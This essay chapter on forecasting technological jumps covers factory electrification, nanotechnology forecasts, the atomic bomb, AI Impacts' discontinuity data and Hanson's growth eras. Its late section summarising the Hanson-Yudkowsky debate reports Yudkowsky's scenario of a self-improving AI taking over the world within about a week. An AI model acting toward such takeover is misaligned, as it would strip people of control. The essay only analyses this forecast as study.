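### Electric motors in factories

A technology can work well and be on sale for decades before it matters much. The economic historian Paul David studied one case, the electrification of American factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they passed half only around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

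David's explanation is that factory owners at first used electric motors the way they had used steam engines. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners saved a little fuel by replacing the engine with a large electric motor, but they kept the shafts. The larger savings came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Making these changes required new factories, and firms whose old factories still worked well had good reason to wait.

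The gap here comes entirely after the invention, where exploratory engineering helps least. A similar gap could slow the internet-speed change Drexler hopes for, since his general-purpose factories would also reach firms whose buildings, contracts and habits suit something else. A technology that lets owners rebuild cheaply might shorten the delay, but someone would still have to work out what to rebuild.

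### Nanotechnology from 1986 to 2026

Richard Feynman suggested building things atom by atom in 1959. Drexler published a technical paper on molecular engineering in 1981 and *Engines of Creation* in 1986. In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled their company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The letters survived only near absolute zero because the atoms rested in dimples on the metal, without stable chemical bonds. In 1997, the journalist Pescovitz surveyed the field for the *Los Angeles Times* in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* and found practical applications still scarce.

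Progress since then has come mostly from biology. In 2006 Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, which uses short strands as staples to hold a long one in almost any flat shape, and other researchers soon extended it to three dimensions. Designing a new protein, which Drexler had proposed in 1981 as a first step toward molecular manufacturing, was rare in 2003 and is now fairly routine with AI software. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design. Works in Progress describes one proposal to combine DNA origami and protein design in a molecular 3D printer, with a frame and moving parts made of DNA. As of October 2026, forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has a general-purpose molecular factory or anything close to one.

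Many of the people who saw the technology most clearly expected it by now.

| Forecast made | Who made it | What was to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Patrick Arnett, IBM | Transistors reach the atomic scale, if the trend holds | About 2020 |
| 1993 | Drexler | Molecular-sized devices; a million supercomputers in a pocket | About 2015 |
| 1995 | Drexler | Complete assemblers | 2026 |
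| 1999 | Players of an online forecasting game | Nanotechnology | Early 2020s |

Elon University keeps the 1993 forecast in its collection of old predictions. The fastest supercomputer that summer did about 60 billion calculations a second. A good phone now does about 3 trillion, which is about fifty times as many but still short of the forecast by a factor of about 20,000. As for Arnett's trend, transistors in 2022 still contained tens of thousands of atoms each, according to Works in Progress.

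The 1995 date comes from a set of forecasts by members of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists. *A double feature on the extropians* introduces a retrospective on them, in which Drexler, Nick Szabo and five others guessed when people would achieve things like unlimited lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Their dates may show more about enthusiasts than about forecasting in general. If assemblers arrive in the 2050s, Drexler will have been wrong by only a factor of two, but a government that had planned around his date would have been thirty years early.

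The programmer Hal Finney made the best-judged forecast. The game's players had settled on the early 2020s for nanotechnology. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Paths to Uploading*, Finney (1999) predicted that it would keep running into problems and stay twenty years away, as fusion, AI and space colonies had since the 1950s. He was less successful with biotechnology, where he imagined a pill for immortality by 2015.

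What we can infer about difficulty from the forty years depends on how hard people tried. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative supports Drexler's complaint about American programmes. In 2000 its planners described the goal as building large structures atom by atom, but the programme then defined its field as anything between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. So nobody has yet seen what a large, determined programme could do. But the difficulty is itself part of the reason there has been no such programme, because the early steps towards a molecular factory yield few products to sell, which discourages investors.

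### From fission to the bomb

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, arrived soon after the discovery that made them possible. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting and releasing a great deal of energy. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Their estimate was far too low, but it helped persuade governments to take the idea seriously. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, about six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

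Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium-235 without turning a whole country into a factory. The United States came fairly close to becoming one. The Manhattan Project spent about two billion dollars, employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, and pursued several methods of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work.

The project also practised design-ahead, with mixed results. Physicists at Los Alamos designed a gun that would fire one piece of uranium into another, long before the factories had produced enough uranium to try it. The design was good enough to be used on Hiroshima without a full-scale test. They designed a similar gun for plutonium, relying on tiny samples made in particle accelerators. In 1944 the first plutonium from reactors turned out to contain an impurity that would have made the gun's charge explode too early and fizzle.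 They had to abandon the design and develop a much harder one, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives. Some of the best physicists alive had done the calculations for both guns, but the plutonium gun failed because of a property of the material that nobody could measure until they had more of it.

### What separates the long gaps from the short one

Tsiolkovsky and Babbage were right about the principles, so good physics doesn't explain the difference. Money explains only some of it. Physicists have understood fusion, the joining of light nuclei, since the 1930s, and the United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952. Yet despite decades of generous funding, no fusion plant sells electricity in 2026. Fission power also took longer than the bomb, though the gap was smaller. The bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and the first reactor to supply a power grid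 came more than fifteen years after it.

Nanofactories are much more like power stations than atomic bombs, because their whole attraction is that they would make goods cheaply, in quantity, with very few errors. A bomb has to work only once, and in 1945 its buyer hardly cared about the price, whereas a power station has to run for decades and compete with coal. The bomb project also needed few new tools for making tools. Its builders scaled up chemical plants, magnets and pumps, but a nanofactory needs instruments that nobody has yet built at any size. The comparison suggests asking whether a crude, expensive version of a foreseen technology would satisfy somebody, and whether existing industry can make the parts.

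However, these cases are a weak basis for a rule, partly because the length of a gap depends on when one starts counting. Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, without knowing which element would sustain one. The atomic bomb came eleven years after that application, but 31 years after H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because people remember striking examples and forget the rest.

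A list written in advance avoids the second problem. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them, which suggests great overconfidence. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but they also accepted odds as good as five to one on a separate list of "less likely" innovations, which implies that they thought each of the 100 was more than 83% likely.

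The panel gave its highest marks to cheap worldwide communication and computers in business, and its lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs like excavation. The tools for nuclear excavation already existed, since the United States had dug a crater 100 metres deep with a nuclear explosive in 1962, but almost nobody wanted a canal made that way.

Still, 45% in 33 years is a respectable record for technologies that mostly didn't exist yet. Seeing a technology clearly is some evidence that it will arrive, but much weaker evidence of when.

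### Hanson's 10–30%

Hanson did estimate the distance to full nanotechnology, at one to three centuries. He based this on a guess that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and added that he would love to hear more expert estimates.

If progress is linear and 27 years covered a share *f* of the distance, the time left is 27 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years. If the completed share instead doubles every ten years, the time left is 10 × log₂(1/*f*) years, because the share must double log₂(1/*f*) times to reach 1.

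| Share covered by 2013 | Years left on a straight line | Years left if the share doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 243 (arrival in 2256) | 33 (arrival in 2046) |
| 30% | 63 (arrival in 2076) | 17 (arrival in 2030) |

The choice of curve affects the wait more than the choice between 10% and 30%. Tripling the share shortens the wait by a factor of about four on the straight line and about two on the doubling curve, but switching from the line to the curve at 10% shortens it by a factor of seven.

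Hanson meant his remark about acceleration to justify the straight line. On the doubling curve, the second half of those 27 years would have covered about two and a half times as much ground as the first half. But nobody has a good measure of the share completed, and an observer who is unsure whether the total is 10% or 30% could well miss that speedup. The years since 2013 are a better check. In the most optimistic entry in the table, the world is about 74% of the way there in 2026 and finishes in 2030, which is very hard to reconcile with the state of the laboratories. The entry for 2046 is much harder to dismiss, since it puts the share at only 25% now.

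Neither curve allows for some steps being harder than others. If the last tenth of the route contains a problem nobody can solve, the share completed could stay at 90% for a century.

### When nobody can see the way

Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur had been gloomy because their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, and they couldn't tell why. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes, and got reliable figures of their own. The glider they built from these in 1902 flew well, and after that they mainly needed an engine and propellers.

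Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction. Researchers discovered fission five years later, and the bomb was built within twelve years of the speech.

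Both men knew more about their subject than almost anyone alive, but each was missing one thing, and neither could know how long it would take to find. The chapter on Foresight Institute's site gives another reason experts err in this direction. They know the tools of their own field but can't anticipate the ones that will come from other fields. A Du Pont biologist recalled in the chapter that finding the structure of a single protein could take a whole career in the 1950s, but sometimes took only a few months by about 1990. In 2022, the AI program AlphaFold provided predicted structures for some 200 million proteins.

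It would be a mistake to make this a rule too. People quote Wright and Rutherford because they were memorably wrong, but few people collect the pessimists who correctly said that something was fifty years off. A technology that we can't see clearly may be near or far, so a forecaster should give a wide range of dates.

### A sketched design and a working example

Forecasters have different evidence about nanotechnology and AGI. Drexler has described advanced nanotechnology in some detail, down to bearings and motors, but the tools to build it are missing. Living cells show that molecular machines can assemble molecules, but cells work in water with soft parts and don't make products like jet engines. For AGI, the human brain shows that a roughly 1.4 kg physical system using about 20 watts can do all the intellectual work that people do. But there is no agreed design for AGI, and no equivalent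 of the rocket equation for calculating how good a given AI system will be at science or management.

A working example shows that a technology is possible, but it may not show how to build it. Works in Progress points out that birds proved heavier-than-air flight possible, yet aeroplanes fly on different principles, with separate engines and wings, and machines that flap like birds have never worked well. The brain may be a similarly poor guide to building AGI. But developers may not need to understand the brain to succeed, just as the Wrights didn't need to understand feathers.

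Saffo's warning therefore applies most directly to nanotechnology, where a detailed picture has repeatedly made the goal look closer than it was. People who forecast AGI are more often in Wilbur Wright's position in 1901. They can build and test things now, but they don't know whether the remaining work will take a few months of testing or several discoveries that nobody has thought to look for. Finney expected AI and nanotechnology to stay on the horizon together, but AI has moved much faster since 1999, even though it began with the vaguer plan.

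## How often past technologies jumped

Estimating how often technology jumps takes many trends measured in the same way, so a handful of cases such as fission, fusion and electric motors isn't enough. AI Impacts collected such trends between 2015 and 2020 to learn whether AI is likely to jump. Katja Grace, who ran the group, told Filan in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* that if somebody claims a technology will probably see a huge jump, a natural check is whether other things see huge jumps.

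### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search that started from about ninety suggestions. Some came from people answering an online question or hoping for a cash reward, and the researchers found others by searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. They favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

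The researchers also had to choose what to measure. A better cotton gin (a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton) might raise the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaning it, or injure fewer people. A jump in one of these measures might not appear in the others.

They then predicted each point in a trend from the earlier points. They assumed either a straight line or constant percentage growth, unless the trend clearly had some other shape, and leaned towards constant percentage growth when in doubt. If progress seemed to have sped up, they waited for two surprising points in a row before treating the new rate as the trend.

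Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and has now reached 800. The rise of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a trend that grows by a fraction *g* each year, a rise from *x* to *y* equals ln(*y*/*x*)/ln(1 + *g*) years of progress, and the researchers again subtract the time that has passed. Because of this subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress in one day doesn't count as a jump.

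The group called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. The second label matters because many old records are sparse. If historians can only estimate book production once every fifty or hundred years, it isn't surprising when one estimate is a century ahead of the trend.

### Ten events

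AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in April 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It reports 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. They came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
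| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
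| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Nuclear weapons produced the largest of these jumps. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the ratio at five million by 1960. The earlier progress amounts to two doublings in a thousand years. At that rate, the roughly eleven doublings from two to 4,500 would have taken some 5,600 years. A figure like 7,000 years comes from this kind of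 rough calculation.

Explosive energy per kilogram jumped in 1945, but the cost of destruction fell over the next several years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear progress in explosive energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that during the war, and probably for some years after it, a bomb cost about as much to make as conventional explosives of the same energy. By 1950, with development costs spread over more than a hundred weapons, bombing with them was perhaps ten times cheaper than firebombing.

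The *Great Eastern* mattered much less. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship would be a good idea. He meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but its owners never found enough passengers or cargo to fill it. After years of losses, they sold it in 1864 to a company that used it to lay cables. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that, by many measures, it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. The Paris Gun also mattered less. Germany used it in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 42 km, but they were small and could not be aimed at anything smaller than a city.

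The first transatlantic telegraph was a bigger change, though it worked for only about a month. The fastest ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London. The cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, which made it much faster for short messages, but ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Several famous inventions are missing from the list. The printing press didn't produce a robust jump in the number of books, but it did speed up growth, from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. Penicillin produced no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Deaths began falling fastest slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely, and an older medicine had worked nearly as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are very doubtful. Neither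 of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress.

### What the large jumps have in common

Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years before anyone flew nonstop across the Atlantic. None of that progress showed up in the record for crossing the ocean, because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. By the time one could, it was about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liner. The speed of Atlantic crossings therefore jumped by more than three centuries' worth of progress at once, although people who followed aviation had seen steady improvement.

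Missiles also brought a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs an initial speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The record aeroplane crossing in 1945, in a Lockheed Constellation, averaged 288 knots. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. Molecular manufacturing might jump in the same way once its steadily falling costs dropped below those of ordinary factories.

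Nuclear weapons have a more physical threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that weak nuclear bombs, slightly better than TNT, were therefore never an option. Even centuries of half-hearted research would have produced no bomb at all until it produced a very powerful one. The bomb also used a newly discovered source of energy. The new superconductors similarly surprised physicists. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, until researchers found one in 1987 that worked above 90.

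Large jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship (11 of 16 had at least one), than in trends that tracked how well a product did its main job (none of six). AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for ways to improve a measure they care about, and usually find plenty of small ones. If few people have tried to improve a feature, one determined effort may be able to improve it a lot all at once. Brunel did this with ship size, and the German army did it with altitude.

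Six measures are too few to prove much, but this pattern favours Hanson in his dispute with Drexler. Hanson pictured gradual improvement in the cost, speed and reliability of molecular production, which are the things manufacturers would work hardest on. The pattern counts less against Drexler's military fears, since a state might pay almost anything for a single feature in a weapon.

Jumps often came with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. She describes the pattern as a quick observation that still needs checking. If it holds, a jump would be a warning of more fast progress to come.

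### What the 32% can support

The researchers picked trends partly because they suspected a jump, so the 32% is too high for technology in general, and they call it a loose upper bound. The size of the overestimate depends on the trends they didn't examine. If a tenth of all trends are as likely to contain a large jump as the ones they picked, and only 5% of the rest contain one, the overall share is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 8%. There is also a smaller error in the other direction, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

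Double counting doesn't seem to have inflated the result. The Pyramid of Djoser appears in three trends of building height, and the *Great Eastern* in two of ship size. But if one counts areas of technology instead of trends, nine of the 21 areas (43%) had a large, robust jump.

The choice of measure can raise or lower the rate. Someone who picks the measure after the event can find a jump in almost any new technology, as with the telegraph and short messages. So the chance that something about a technology will jump is higher than 32%, but the chance that its cost or overall usefulness will jump is probably much lower, judging by the trends that tracked performance.

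The choice of curve matters as much. Royal Navy warships grew in size faster and faster until the 1860s, and their growth fits a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity at a definite date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400, and the warships had no jumps over ten years. Since the researchers didn't normally try such curves, they probably counted too many jumps in accelerating trends. They also preferred percentage growth in doubtful cases, which has the opposite effect. For example, a straight line through the two rough figures for explosives would make the atomic bomb three million years early.

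They exclude inventions that start a measure from zero, as well as any data point with fewer than two earlier ones. This lowers the count, and the rate therefore can't cover inventions that do something nobody could do before. The first molecular factory would count only if it suddenly improved an existing measure, such as the strength of materials or the price of goods.

The thresholds also work better for slow trends than for fast ones. A measure that doubles every year could leap 500-fold in a day and still be only nine years ahead of its trend, which is too little for AI Impacts to record. A century of progress is a far larger jump in computing than in the height of pyramids.

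For a forecaster, the rate of jumps is more useful than the 32% figure, which is the chance that a trend has a large jump somewhere in its recorded history, and that history may be thousands of years long. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. That rate implies about a 5% chance of one in a given fifty-year period, although jumps have been more common since 1800. For estimating whether a technology will reach a particular level in a jump, the share of progress that came from jumps is more relevant, since a jump from 50 to 64 on a scale of 100 passes over 14 levels at once. On average, about 14% of the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. The right figure for an important measure is probably lower, given how the group chose its trends. A large jump is therefore unlikely but far from impossible.

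### Hanson's eras of growth

Hanson makes a historical argument for sudden change. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he models two million years of world output as a series of eras with steady growth rates, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each era, and about a hundred times as fast as in the era before. His figures vary between versions, including a May 2000 draft and his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

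| Era | Output doubles every (2000 draft) | Output doubles every (2008 article) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | About 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 15 years |
| Next, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | A week to a month |

The two figures for industry differ because the industrial revolution isn't over in the model Hanson prefers in the draft. The economy was doubling about every 15 years and still speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

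The model combines an old way of growing, which would produce *x* by itself, with a new one that would produce *y*. Total output is

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*),

where *a* controls how sharp the transition is. The growth rate of the total is then an average of the two separate rates, and the new one has a weight of *y*ᵃ/(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ). If *a* is large, the weight shifts almost at once when *y* overtakes *x*. If *a* is close to zero, it shifts very slowly. The best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

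The length of each transition follows from these values. For the new rate's weight to go from one-eleventh to ten-elevenths, *y*/*x* must grow by a factor of 100^(1/*a*). For farming that factor is about 7, or a little under three doublings, which took some 2,500 years. For industry it is about 71 doublings, which take roughly 450 years at 6.3 years each. Hanson calls such transitions sudden because each took less time than output had needed to double in the era before. This is a generous use of the word for industry, whose transition lasted about half of the farming era's 909-year doubling time.

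Hanson's projection assumes that the next speedup will resemble earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The 2008 article's range of a "week to a month" is harder to reproduce. It uses speedups of 60 to 250, but dividing 15 years by those gives three weeks to three months, so the range seems to rely on the older 6.3-year figure. If the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, the same 71 doublings would take about three years.

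Hanson is vaguer about when this might happen. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and, by 2008, ten in the industrial era, which would make the next era overdue. He also considers an earlier era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. If the industrial era also lasts for 16 doublings, the change would come around 2075.

### How much the eras can show

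Two past transitions are weak evidence about a third, even if Hanson is right that the speedups all come from the same distribution. If three numbers are drawn independently from one distribution, the chance that the third lies between the first two is only one in three. Counting the era of brain growth adds another speedup and raises the chance that the next one falls within the earlier range to one in two, but Hanson concedes that brain growth isn't obviously growth in output. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* finds another leap of 60- to 250-fold hard to believe.

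The early data are also very poor. Only two of the 54 points in the series are earlier than 10,000 BC. Hanson used estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who inferred output from population for most of history. The hunting era depends largely on a genetic estimate that about 10,000 of our ancestors were alive two million years ago. Growing from 10,000 to about 4 million people takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Starting from 100,000 would take only 5.3 doublings, or one about every 370,000 years. A commenter on Overcoming Bias wondered whether the old estimates were made by assuming exponential growth, in which case the fit would prove little.

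Other researchers see one long acceleration instead of separate eras. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) explains it with a feedback loop. More output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. In this view, the industrial revolution was a steep part of a continuous process. Hanson tested a simple accelerating curve, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.7% for his three-era model. But the three-era model has eight adjustable numbers, which makes its close fit to 54 data points less impressive. The accelerating curve he tested also went to infinity in 2004, which no version of Davidson's explanation requires.

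Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. This fit predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, when the actual rise was 37-fold. It came close on the eventual growth rate but put the crossover to industry in 2060, forty years later than the fit to the full data. Under his preferred model, the old and new modes should have had equal weight in 2020, with the world economy growing by about 5.7% a year. Actual growth has been closer to 3%. Official figures may miss some of the value of new goods, but the economy doesn't seem to be speeding up towards a six-year doubling.

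The magazine article opens with Hanson expecting a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On Overcoming Bias he called this a bit too bold, and said his last draft had only claimed that such a change may come. The evidence supports little more than that modest claim. World growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so it would be rash to assume that it can't happen again, but we can infer very little from the record about when it would happen or by how much growth would speed up.

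### Doubting one kind of suddenness and expecting another

Hanson's doubts about Drexler are compatible with his view that the economy might one day double every few weeks, largely because output still passes through every level on the way up when its growth rate rises. In terms of the analogy, the hikers move faster but still cover all the ground in between. A new way of growing also exists on a small scale long before it dominates. Farmers lived alongside hunters for several thousand years before farming made much difference to world growth.

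Hanson also has different causes in mind. To speed up the whole economy, an innovation has to improve nearly everything. He thinks even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he put at less than 10% of American output in 2008. Wages, by contrast, made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human workers would affect almost every activity. Some advocates of nanotechnology disagreed. IEET's *Next Big Thing*, for example, uses Hanson's eras to support its forecast of a new industrial revolution.

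In Hanson's account too, machine intelligence would lead to rapid growth whether people developed it quickly or slowly. Owners could make new machine workers faster than people can raise and train children, and each one would cost less as computers got cheaper. In Garfinkel's terms, Hanson expects an explosive aftermath without a sudden emergence.

The absence of a jump might not be much comfort to people living through the transition. Under Hanson's formula, if the new doubling time were two weeks and the transition were as gradual as the industrial one, output would rise by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling began. By Christiano's test, this would be a fast takeoff, even though output would never skip a level.

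Hanson's position still has some tension, however. In the 2008 article he argues that systems with many parts improve smoothly, because a large gain in one part adds little to the whole. The world economy has the most parts of all, so by this reasoning it should improve most smoothly, yet by his own account its pace has changed abruptly at least twice. He answers that a very few innovations are exceptions. Drexler could reply that general-purpose factories might be one of them if they made new kinds of machines.

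## Arguments from the nature of intelligence

Someone can accept that large jumps are rare and still expect AGI to arrive in one, if intelligence differs in a relevant way from ships, bridges and superconductors. AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments of this kind and found none convincing, though it calls the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree. Several of the arguments would apply equally to other inventions, so anyone who relies on them has to explain why those inventions didn't arrive in a jump.

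### One key insight

A simple invention may take very few steps to find, and if it is also valuable, each step may bring a great deal of progress. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether intelligence is like this. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week, although he said his argument would hold equally well if this took two years. His argument relied partly on AI improving itself. Hanson could imagine the whole AI industry growing very fast, but he doubted that one project could leave all the others behind.

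Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of mutually improving tools and keep them to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build such a set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people understood as early as he did what computers could do for their users. But his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

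Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to see modern software. He thought good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that the main difference was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

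Hanson listed conditions that would put the best of several competitors far ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. One was lumpy innovation, in which a few large insights account for most of the gain. They disagreed about whether innovation in AI is lumpy. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add one at a time. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share much of it, no developer gets far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight.

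In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He imagines creatures that evolve addition one special case at a time, such as adding 5 to a number, then adding 6 to odd numbers. Anyone who understands addition can do all of these sums, including new ones. If intelligence has a principle like that, a project that finds it could overtake rivals who have collected far more special cases.

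Hanson asked how many such insights Yudkowsky's scenario needs. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would improve it by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. He measured capability by something like economic output, and guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (powers of ten), or at least 66 doublings, to go from unimportant to unstoppable. Yudkowsky's figures were smaller. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson's twenty insights would cover even six orders of magnitude, but somebody would still have to find them in quick succession. Hanson saw no sign of this in AI research, where he found endless variations on a few old architectural ideas.

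Yudkowsky pointed to the brain's defects as evidence that large improvements are available. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that he thought the mental part of research could go at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that you can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Hanson's point seems right. The defects are good evidence that AI can go well beyond human ability, but we can't infer much from them about how quickly anyone will find the improvements.

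Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that took off at all would probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. A processor that runs at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and a little under 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range, since nothing makes the timescale of human life special. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. The pace also depends on things like chemical experiments and chip factories, which don't run faster just because a computer does, so months or years are more likely than his argument suggests.

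AI's history since 2008 partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The leading systems learn from text by a fairly general method. This is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which Hanson liked and Yudkowsky dismissed. But these systems need enormous amounts of text and computing power, and large companies build them, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need so little data that a small group of programmers could get it started.

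People also disagree about how lumpy recent progress has been. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said GPT-4 is better than GPT-3 because of a hundred small improvements, which is what Hanson would expect. Others answer that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, rests on a very simple idea, and that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 mainly in the amount of computation behind it. Both accounts could be true, since a simple idea may need years of small improvements before it is very useful. AI Impacts interviewed Hanson more than a decade after the debate and reported that he still thought AI was unlikely to be lumpy.

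AI Impacts adds that jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. If developers already have the key method, they probably just need to gather enough hardware to run it, and hardware usually improves steadily. The group would change its mind if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps, but nobody has shown either.

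### A better method found later

Researchers may find a slow way of doing something before they find a fast one. Yudkowsky made this point in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, who replied that a slightly worse version of the fast method usually comes first.

Suppose the best AI systems score 50 on some test and gain 10 points a year. Then someone discovers a method that scores only 20 at first but gains 60 points a year. It catches up after a little over seven months, when both methods score 56, and reaches 80 by the end of the year, compared with 60 for the old method. People who watch only the best score see steady progress suddenly become six times faster, while those who know about the new method have seven months' warning. Christiano is right that worse versions come first, since the best score never skips a level, but the old trend was a poor guide, as Yudkowsky argues.

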